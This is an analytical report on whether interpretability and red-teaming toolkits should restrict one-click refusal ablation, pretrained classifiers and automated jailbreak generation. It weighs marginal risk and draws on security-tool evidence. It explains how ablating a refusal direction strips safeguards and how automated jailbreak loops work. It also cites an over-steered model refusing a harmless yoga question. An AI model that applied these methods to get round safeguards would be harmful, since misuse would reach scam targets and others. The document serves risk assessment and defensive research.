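# Which functions to leave out of, or restrict in, interpretability and red-teaming toolkits

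## What these toolkits do and which models they can be used against

An interpretability toolkit is software for reading, explaining and altering the internal computation of an AI model. A red-teaming toolkit tests whether someone can make a model's safeguards fail. Many toolkits of both kinds are free and open source, and safety researchers, auditors and product teams depend on them. The same toolkits can also help someone who wants a model to assist with something harmful. Whoever maintains, funds or reviews a toolkit therefore has to decide what the public version should let users do.

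Three functions make it difficult to decide what to leave out or restrict. One-click ablation removes part of a model's computation with a single command, in this case the part that makes the model refuse requests. Pretrained classifiers are ready-made detectors, for example of harmful intent in a request. Automated jailbreak generation produces inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. All three have everyday uses in research and defence. Their usefulness to an attacker depends heavily on whether the attacker can download the model.

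### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. After training, the weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

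Activations are the numbers the network's layers compute as they process a particular text, so they change from text to text while the weights stay the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

Refusal comes mainly from post-training. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Developers also write jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. The trained model declines many harmful requests, but its tendency to decline is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a person who can change the weights can change that tendency.

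A provider can add further safeguards outside the model. A filter can block harmful requests and answers, a monitor can read the activations for warning signs, and the provider can watch how people use the service and close accounts. These measures work only while the provider controls access, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI adds that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

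Which toolkits can be used against a model depends largely on how the developer released it. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use at all to models whose weights, code and data are freely available to everyone. For decisions about toolkits, two broad cases matter most. A hosted model is one that people reach only through the provider's service. *Guardrails Under Test*, an August 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that the developer of such a model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, modify and pass on, and nobody can recall it. Its users have white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations as well as its answers.

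### What the toolkits do

Interpretability researchers study how a network produces its output so that they can predict what it will do, monitor it for danger or change it. Their toolkits need white-box access. TransformerLens, a well-known library, loads more than 9,000 open models, records any activation the user chooses, and lets the user edit, remove or replace them as the model runs.

Ablation removes components of a network, usually to test an explanation of what they do. Suppose a researcher believes that one component tracks the subject of a sentence. Zeroing that component should then cause errors about the subject and leave most other behavior unchanged. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues list such predictions among the ways to check a claim about a component. They think the field needs more checking because researchers have too often treated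 hypotheses as conclusions.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit built at IBM and uses it to make a model less sycophantic. The toolkit compares the activations behind sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and subtracts the difference while the model runs. In the paper's example, the model sided with a user who had stated an opinion, but gave a more balanced reply when steered. The effect ends when the intervention stops, whereas a change to the weights persists and is included in every copy of the model.

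Other parts of an interpretability toolkit explain what activations stand for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits activations into many units, called features, each ideally standing for one concept. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps for finding such concepts: collect activations from a dataset, learn the recurring patterns in them, give each pattern a readable label, and score how much each contributes to the model's output. Neuronpedia (2026), an interpretability website, offers ready-made results from this kind of work. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and similar internal directions, and can steer models with them. The models it lists, such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are open-weight. Newer methods, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) surveys, translate activations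 into ordinary language so that users can ask questions about them.

A red-teaming toolkit usually works without access to a model's internals. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe using automation at Microsoft to generate prompts, orchestrate attacks and score responses. Their toolkit, introduced in *PyRIT* (2024), works with any model or platform, so a tester can use it on a hosted model without having the weights. Much of its value comes from repeating attempts, because models do not answer the same way every time and one refusal is weak evidence of how often a request will succeed.

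The toolkit then reports what failed. The system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) grades each finding by severity, maps it to published security and compliance frameworks, and shows the results in a dashboard where users can view the individual prompts. A product team needs this detail to fix the failures, but it also makes a thorough report on a weak model a collection of working attacks.

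### The three functions

General-purpose ablation lets the researcher choose what to remove, while the one-click ablation discussed here always suppresses the internal signal that makes the model refuse, then saves the altered model. This is usually called refusal ablation or "abliteration", a blend of ablation and obliteration. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

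Pretrained classifiers include probes, which read a property from a model's activations; safety filters, which read the text going in or coming out; and judges, which decide whether an answer complied with a harmful request. Shipping them ready-trained saves users work. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe needs carefully chosen, labelled data, and that defining the data for a single concept can take substantial human effort. A defender can use the finished detector to flag misuse, while an attacker can use it to see which attempts succeeded or to practise against something that resembles a provider's own filter. A probe finds activations that correlate with a concept, but the model may not use those activations for anything, so a good detector of harmful intent does not necessarily show how to alter the model.

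Automated jailbreak software writes variants of a request, sends them to the target model, uses a judge to score the answers and tries again, at a volume no human team could match. A toolkit that includes a good judge therefore supplies part of what is needed to automate jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues openly acknowledge that their own toolkit has both good and harmful uses, quoting a comparison with a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head.

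Researchers have published methods for all of this. Someone working from a paper has to decide which part of the network to act on and how strongly, then judge whether the resulting model is still usable. Poor choices leave a model that still refuses or no longer works properly. A one-click version makes these decisions in advance, so the user doesn't need to understand them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that the number of altered models and the number of people making them both rose after a new tool let users do with a single command what had required knowledge of model internals.

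Toolkits are meant to reduce effort in this way. Miehling and colleagues say that theirs significantly lowers the barrier to developing and evaluating steering methods, and Poché and colleagues say that putting every step into one package makes the methods easier to apply. This is a real benefit, but it goes to everyone who installs the software, whatever they want it for.

### Which function works against which model

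| Function | Open-weight model | Hosted model | Provider's separate safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click ablation | Works: produces a copy with its refusals largely removed | Does not work without the weights | Does not touch it |
| Pretrained classifiers | Can read activations and judge answers | Can judge answers but not read activations | Can stand in for the filter during practice, if the two are similar |
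| Automated jailbreak generation | Works, though ablation may make it unnecessary | Can work through the ordinary interface, where the provider may notice | Succeeds only if the request and the answer also pass the filter |

Ablation requires a model's weights, and a hosted model's weights stay with its provider, so a toolkit with one-click ablation adds nothing to what a person can do directly to a hosted model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data), which can change its behaviour but doesn't give them activations to ablate. If someone stole the weights, the hosted model would become something like an open one, but no confirmed, publicly documented case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

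A person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine faces no filters or monitoring unless they install them, and has no account to lose. The model's own refusals are often the only safeguard left, and ablation targets them. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. An unguarded copy of a leading open-weight model is therefore less than a year behind the best hosted models on cyber tasks, though the finding does not extend to other abilities.

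Classifiers and jailbreak generators matter for both open-weight and hosted models. A jailbreak is an input, so anyone with an account can send one. Some automated methods need full access to the model because they use its internals to calculate how to adjust the input, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not give that access. Even without that access, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find flaws in similar hosted models that are harder to find by running the hosted models alone. An attack developed privately on an open-weight model may then need only a few tries against the hosted one, which gives the provider less to notice.

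### Novices, skilled attackers and defenders

One-click functions make the most difference to novices, meaning people who want harmful output but cannot carry out the published method, because the functions supply the missing skill. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. If a tool removes the need for skill, only the lack of incentive holds these users back. Novices vary widely in ability, however. AISI grades cyber tasks at four levels. The lowest is the "technical non-expert", someone like a data analyst who is comfortable with computers but knows little about security, and the highest assumes ten or more years of experience. A person well below the lowest level may struggle even to install a toolkit, but may not need one, because other people's altered models circulate on the same public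 sites as the originals.

A skilled attacker can rebuild the function from the literature, so leaving it out of a toolkit delays them, perhaps by days, but prevents little. A polished toolkit mostly helps them make more attempts against more models with less supervision. Restrictions that stop novices may do almost nothing against skilled attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report* singles out highly motivated malicious actors as the concern with open-weight models.

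Defenders and researchers need the same operations for other reasons, and often need more of them. An attacker can stop at the first success, but a red team has to cover as many kinds of failure as it can and estimate how likely each one is. Bullwinkel and colleagues found fully manual testing impractical once Microsoft had many products to test. They also test for harmful output that ordinary users get by accident, which they think is probably worse than the same output given to someone who worked to get it. Developers can also use jailbreak generators to produce training data, because they need concrete examples of failure before they can train a model to resist them.

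Among these defenders, a large company can build whatever a public toolkit leaves out, but an independent researcher usually cannot. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he found so little open-source software for looking inside models. Leaving functions out would therefore hurt independent researchers most. Maintainers cannot tell from a public download what kind of user is downloading the toolkit, which is the main reason to consider access checks.

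### The order of the decision

The first thing to assess is how much harm the release would make possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If that is close to nothing, a restriction protects nobody. The maintainer can then examine each function separately, since ablation, classifiers and jailbreak generation work on different targets and a single rule for "dangerous tools" would fit them badly. The last thing to consider is what research would go undone, and what weaknesses would not be found in time, if a function were left out.

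Once the maintainer has both estimates, it makes sense to choose between omitting the function, releasing a reduced version, vetting users, delaying release or setting licence terms. Publication comes last because it is the hardest step to undo. Copies of open-source code, like copies of weights, stay in circulation after a maintainer changes their mind, so it is easier to loosen a restriction later than to impose one. The maintainer will still have to revisit the decision after release, as new models and rival tools change the original estimate of risk.

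## Estimating how much a function lowers the barrier to attack

Some people who misuse a tool would have caused the same harm without it. Researchers call the extra harm from a release its marginal risk. Without an estimate of marginal risk, people can overstate it by blaming the tool for every harmful use, or understate it by assuming that anyone can already do what a published paper describes.

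### What makes an attack hard

An attacker needs skill, time, money and hardware, and risks getting caught. People who certify secure hardware already score requirements like these separately. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out a method for smartcards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators give points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to it and equipment. They do this once for "identification", which is devising the attack and showing that it works, and again for "exploitation", which is repeating it on another device. The method assumes that a different person repeats the attack using a step-by-step script from the first attacker. That person often needs less time and expertise. If the first attacker has extracted a master key that every device shares, repeating the attack scores no points.

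A reader of a paper on refusal ablation still has to do a good deal of work to identify what to ablate, while a one-click function is much closer to a ready-made script that leaves the user little to work out.

Automation can also help attackers who are already skilled. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. It focuses on bottlenecks, the stages that slow attackers most, because making an easy stage easier changes little.

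The three toolkit functions affect different parts of the barrier:

| Part of the barrier | One-click ablation | Pretrained classifiers | Automated jailbreak generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Removes most of what it takes to alter a model | Removes the skill of training a detector | Removes much of the skill of writing jailbreaks |
| Time | Removes most of the trial and error | Saves collecting and labelling data | Replaces hours of manual attempts |
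| Money | Little change | Saves the cost of labelling | Can add to it, if the provider charges for every attempt |
| Hardware | No change: the user still has to run the model | Little change | Little change for a hosted target |
| Chance of getting caught | No change: already close to nil on a private machine | Can lower it, by allowing practice out of the provider's sight | Can raise it on a hosted model, because of the volume of attempts |

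How much a function lowers the barrier also depends on the hardware needed to run the model, which is easy to overlook. One-click ablation of an open-weight model adds little if few people can run the model, however much skill it saves. If the model fits on a laptop, the same function removes nearly all of the barrier.

Maintainers can measure part of this. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring the time a task takes against a baseline, the success rate, the expertise required and the ability to repeat the task across targets. A maintainer could divide volunteers of known skill into three groups and ask them to attempt a harmless stand-in task, the first group with the published paper, the second with the best free tool and the third with the new function. The difference between the second and third groups' results is the one relevant to the release decision.

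### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the most widely used method for comparing a release with what already exists. Its six steps were written for open-weight models, but they work for a toolkit function with small changes.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is and what resources they have. "Criminals will misuse ablation" is too vague to assess. "People who can't program will use an altered model to write scam emails" is specific enough.
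2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse already happens without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters, and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assessor compares the release with the situation in steps 2 and 3. It is also possible to compare an open release with a restricted one, but only after checking how well the restrictions hold, since the safeguards on hosted models fail too.
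5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with defences that do not exist yet.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues assess the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own code, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open-weight model. They judged it considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Substitutes existed here too, from photo editors to a Telegram bot that had made more than 100,000 such images. But open-weight image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the adapted model, people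 with no expertise could use it on a phone or laptop. Defences were also weak. Since older tools existed in both cases, it mattered more how easy the new tool was for non-experts to use and whether anyone could do much about the result.

Their low rating for finding software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so it can't be assumed to hold now. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how, by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model with restricted access, could find and exploit flaws with little human help. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months on cyber tasks, so an assessment of this kind soon goes out of date.

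The framework's creators also acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of misuse and gives no way to weigh benefits against risks or to count what people lose when a developer decides not to release. Few people carry it out in full. Kapoor and colleagues found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. That has not changed much. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing a release with existing tools, and notes that most evaluations do not do so systematically. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with hosted ones.

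### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model. If they work from published papers, 2% succeed, which is 20 people. With a one-click function, 30% succeed, which is 300 people, so the function adds 280 people who succeed.

If an equally easy free tool already exists and 29% succeed with it, then 290 people succeed without the function, and the function adds only 10. Its marginal risk is 28 times lower because of the other tool, even though the function itself hasn't changed.

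The result is just as sensitive to other changes:

| Invented case | Succeed without the function | Succeed with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable tool exists | 20 | 300 | 280 |
| An equally easy free tool exists | 290 | 300 | 10 |
| A free tool exists but is hard to use, so 10% succeed | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| An equally easy tool exists, and 10,000 people are interested | 2,900 | 3,000 | 100 |
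| An equally easy tool exists, but the function reaches 500 more people who would not have found it | 290 | 450 | 160 |

If the existing substitute is clumsy, releasing the function still adds most of the risk it would add if there were no substitute. The existence of another tool is therefore a weak defence unless people without much skill can use it. The last row depends on how prominent the toolkit is, because a well-known, well-documented toolkit can bring in people who had never heard of the obscure alternative. Nobody knows how many people are interested. Download counts of modified models give some idea, but many downloaders have no harmful purpose.

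The 29% would also be uncertain in practice. If the true figure for the existing tool is between 20% and 30%, the function adds between 0 and 100 people. A small difference between two rough estimates is very uncertain, so a maintainer who reports "10" without a range overstates how precisely they know it.

Counting the people who succeed leaves out how often each of them acts and how much damage follows. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate these first without AI and then with it, and ask experts for ranges as well as best guesses. In the invented example, suppose the 20 people who succeed anyway make 5 attempts a year each, and automation raises this to 50. Their total rises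 from 100 attempts to 1,000, even though no additional people succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues call this throughput uplift, and for jailbreak generators it may be a larger effect than the increase in the number of people who succeed.

"Success" also needs a definition. In the example, it means getting a model to comply, not doing harm with the answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. If it isn't, 280 more people with compliant models may not mean many more capable attackers. For a scam email, the model's answer is most of what the attacker needs. The same increase of 280 people could therefore be alarming or nearly harmless, depending on step 1 of the framework.

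Finally, the result should be an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Adding ten people to 290 is an increase of about 3%, which is tolerable for spam but perhaps not for an attack that could kill thousands.

### When publication helps defenders more

The estimate so far covers only attackers. Publishing an attack also informs defenders, and security researchers have long argued that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the conditions under which this is true.

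On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge or got it from each other anyway, and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what a researcher publishes. A new insight helps highly capable people who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less capable people, since experts could write it from the paper. A tool that is very easy to use also helps people with almost no skill.

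On the defenders' side, the estimate depends on whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a fix once they hear of it, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily that fix can reach everyone who needs it.

Nearly all of these points favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch, a small correction to the code, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think disclosure is often good for security, at least after the software's maker has had time to write the patch.

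They contrast this with a researcher's 2003 disclosure of a weakness in master-key systems. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the key that opened every door, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths were angry, with some reason, because knowing about the problem did little to help building owners fix it.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the locks. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no one can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detectors don't fully solve the problem, because attackers can practise against them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment in which researchers used a detector to filter a text generator's output. The fake articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively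 concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant share of cases.

They were writing before today's chatbots and were thinking more about social habits than model weights. Their criteria still apply, but they lead to different conclusions for hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model is fairly close to ordinary software. Its provider can respond to a published jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting a filter, and every user gets the change at once, although the fix may stop one wording of an attack and not another. An open-weight model is closer to the locks. The developer can release a more resistant version, but people keep the copies they have, and someone who wants an unguarded model has no reason to update. Publishing an automated attack on an open-weight model can therefore help the developer build the next model without protecting anyone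 from misuse of the current one.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Maintainers often defend a release by saying that the capability is already available or soon will be. They can check the first claim against existing tools, but the second is a prediction about what other people will do.

Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both from the decision. They think a researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Kapoor and colleagues count existing tools, as any estimate of marginal risk must. They have the better case when those tools are public, easy to use and impossible to withdraw. Withholding an equivalent function would deny it to every researcher who wanted it, and in the invented example it would stop 10 people in 1,000.

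Shevlane and Dafoe's objection is hard to answer for tools that do not exist yet. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that two maintainers are each about to release a one-click function when nothing like it is available. Each expects the other to publish, concludes that their own release will add only 10 successful misusers, and goes ahead. Together they add 280 successful misusers, compared with none if both had held back. Each maintainer's estimate was correct given the other's release, but the two estimates add up to only 20.

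The same thing can happen gradually. If each new tool is slightly easier to use than the last and adds 10 successful misusers, their number grows from 20 to 300 over 28 releases, though each release looks negligible compared with the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between a developer's current and previous open-weight releases for the same reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score for similar reasoning, because version 3.0 of its framework lets it justify deployment on the grounds that the increase in risk relative to competitors is small. One remedy is to fix a reference date and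 report the total change since then alongside the change due to the latest tool.

The prediction that someone else will publish a function anyway is sometimes true. If one determined publisher can make it available to everyone, the others can only delay this by withholding it. A two-year delay might let developers prepare, but a two-week delay is probably not worth what researchers would lose. Anyone relying on this argument should be able to say who the other publisher is and when they are likely to publish.

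A third version of the argument is that released tools only recreate what top-tier intrusion groups already have. Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, describes this as the usual defence of people who release offensive security tools. Even if that is true, it applies only to those groups. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by its effect on the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to affect, when many others have less talent and computing power.

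### Evidence from computer security

Computer security has had this dispute for decades over free tools that let a tester break into a network as a criminal would. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, remarked in *VB2020* (2020) that there was very little evidence for either side, and set out to collect some. Litvak explains in *The OST map* that he compiled well-known open-source offensive tools in many configurations to capture patterns in their code, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 80 projects, plus 29 script-based tools added from security companies' reports, while ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

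Litvak found that attackers at every level used the tools, from gangs who pasted in code they barely understood to groups working for governments. Free tools saved criminal groups the cost of building their own. Some capable groups used them because a popular public tool can make an attacker harder to identify. One such group used a public testing tool for its first entry into a network because, if the attempt failed, the traces could have come from anybody. However, Litvak also showed that defenders can search for a public tool's code and find malware they had missed.

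Two of his findings closely match the worked example. ZDNet reports that attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even when they were clearly powerful. Attackers also ignored free tools for stealing passwords, because underground forums offered better ones. Ease of use and the quality of substitutes seem to have determined which tools criminals adopted. Litvak concluded that researchers who publish offensive tools should make them more complex to use, or at least leave distinctive values in the code so that defenders can recognise it.

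Litvak's study shows who used the tools, but it can't show how many attacks would have failed without them. It would also miss code that attackers had disguised well enough. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the tools' benefits was still missing.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) comes closer to measuring an effect. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, commissioned the study and supplied much of the data. It covers almost 60,000 software flaws published between 2017 and 2020, records of how nearly 500 organisations fixed them, and detections of real attacks from Fortinet and other sources. Cyentia studied what happens when someone publishes exploit code, a program that demonstrates or carries out an attack on a flaw, before a patch is available.

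When exploit code came before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. The institute tested two ways early code might still help defenders. It might have spurred organisations to fix flaws sooner, but fixes took 63 days on average, compared with 53 when the patch came first. If it merely helped defenders notice attacks that were happening anyway, detection rules should have appeared sooner, but they appeared later. The institute concluded that early publication helps attackers. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) complicates the finding about detection. It uses public exploit code to write detection rules, and for 33 flaws, such code was available a median of 22 days before the first published rule.

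The institute also compared flaws with and without public exploit code. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. These figures need more caution, because people write exploit code for the flaws most worth attacking, so some of the difference would exist even if nobody published the code. Early exploit code may also be most common for flaws that were already drawing attention, which weakens the 98-day result too. The institute says it ruled out all other explanations for the shift, but it tested only two. Its figures also imply that about four in five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks, and that roughly two thirds of the flaws attackers did use had no public code.

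A newer study suggests the opposite. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The additional disclosures could have helped attackers, but attackers did not exploit more flaws. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Anthropic chose the firms, so they were not a random sample, and the study covers only a few months.

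The two results are compatible because Cyentia studied working attack code that became public before a fix did, while Mosk studied flaws that firms mostly found in their own products, using a tool outsiders did not have. Together they suggest that publishing information about weaknesses is much safer when defenders have had a head start.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The head start helps because a patch is coming. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, there is no patch to wait for, so the security evidence offers little support for briefly delaying the release of one-click ablation. The evidence applies better to jailbreaks of hosted models, because the provider can use the delay to prepare a fix.

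A toolkit function's effect could also last longer than any effect Cyentia measured. Exploit code attacks one flaw and becomes less useful as organisations install the fix, whereas a toolkit function applies a general method, and its maintainers may update it to handle each new model.

In most of these cases, too, the attacker breaks into a computer whose owner wants to keep them out and may notice. A person who removes the refusals from a model on their own machine has no such opponent. Anyone later harmed by the misuse, such as the recipient of a scam, has no access to the model and so can't fix it.

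Fortinet's devices could record attacks on thousands of flaws because the attacks crossed monitored networks. But nobody records what people do with an altered model at home, and a scam email doesn't reveal which toolkit, if any, its author used. Model toolkits therefore have no equivalent of the 98-day figure, and a maintainer has to rely instead on tests with volunteers and on how far a function changes what a novice can do.

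## Deciding on one-click ablation

Refusal ablation began as a finding about how language models work. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in its activations. Other people then turned the finding into tools that almost anyone can run. A maintainer has to decide how much of those tools' functionality to include in a research toolkit.

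### One direction, then several

The activations at any one point in a model form a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the further the arrow extends in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

Removing a vector's component along a direction means deleting the part that points that way and keeping the rest. If someone walks 3 km east and 4 km north, removing the northward component leaves them 3 km east of where they started. If r is a vector of length one in the chosen direction, the vector x becomes x − (x · r)r, where x · r is the length of x's component along r. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place.

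Arditi and colleagues compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction that separated them. When they removed the activations' component along this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction, models also refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The second test rules out the possibility that refusal merely relies on the direction, since in that case removing it would still stop refusals but adding more of it would not cause them.

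The paper claims to prove that such a direction exists, but leaves open whether it represents refusal or something like "danger". *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises later work that found families of directions able to control refusal, and other work that distinguished a model's recognition of a harmful request from its refusal to answer. A jailbroken model may still recognise that a request is harmful while answering it.

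In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. Each category had its own direction, typically 50 to 70 degrees away from the others. But pushing a model along any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

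"A single direction" is therefore too simple a description of how refusal works inside a model, but it describes fairly well how easily someone can control refusal, which is what matters for a release decision.

### Five functions behind one button

One-click tools combine several functions that a maintainer can consider separately.

| Function | What it gives a researcher | What it gives someone who wants an unguarded model |
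|---|---|---|
| Temporary ablation for measurement | A test of what refusal depends on | Little without programming, since the effect ends when the intervention stops |
| Automatic choice of settings | A strong, consistent attack for testing defences | Most of the skill they lack |
| Permanent change to the weights | Little that temporary ablation does not | A model that no longer needs the toolkit |
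| Export of the altered model | An exact copy for another laboratory to check | A file that one person can share with everyone |
| Hosted use without code | A convenient demonstration | Access without skill or hardware |

Interpretability research most clearly needs temporary ablation. Arditi and colleagues show mathematically that their permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect as their temporary ablation, so a researcher who wants to know whether refusal depends on a direction learns nothing extra from the permanent version. The permanent version mainly adds convenience, because the altered model runs in ordinary software and people can share it.

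Whether a toolkit should choose the settings automatically is harder to judge. A researcher studying one model can choose them by hand and may learn something from doing so, but a researcher testing a defence needs an attack as strong as the ones real attackers use. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested six existing defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With one defence, the model complied with 6.8% of harmful requests after standard ablation, but with 82.3% after an automated tool had searched for the best settings. With another, compliance rose from 4.4% to 85.3%. A team that ran only standard ablation would have thought that both defences worked.

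Even so, the search can report a success rate without giving the user a finished model. Muhamed and colleagues published their defence and the code for evaluating it, but no new uncensored models. FAR.AI's safety-gap toolkit measures what a model will do without its safeguards, which also requires a stripped model only during the test.

Export and hosted use have weaker research justifications. A laboratory can usually check another's result by rerunning the code on the same public weights. For the largest models, the only remaining obstacle is the hardware needed to run them, and hosted use removes it.

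A sensible division would keep general-purpose temporary ablation in the public toolkit and leave out both the command that saves a model with its refusals removed and any hosted version of it. Any automatic search would return measurements and discard the altered model. These limits would mainly affect novices, since a programmer can restore the missing step in a few lines because standard machine-learning libraries already save weights.

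### How easy removal has become

The Financial Times (FT) and Alice, an AI security company, tested this in May 2026. The FT used a free tool from GitHub to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the FT's report. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

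The test is good evidence that the tool requires little skill. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the report gives no success rate and doesn't assess whether its example answers are accurate, and a model that answers a question about poison may get it wrong.

The tool's author told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but downloads don't equal users, because one person can download many models and automated systems download them too. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

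The tool's author counted more than 6,500 models made with it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, in July 2026. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an earlier survey of the site, examined 8,608 repositories. According to Muhamed and colleagues, the models it found came from about 1,300 accounts, and more than half were in a format designed for ordinary home computers. The two totals don't show a trend, because the survey covers safety-modified models more broadly than the output of one tool.

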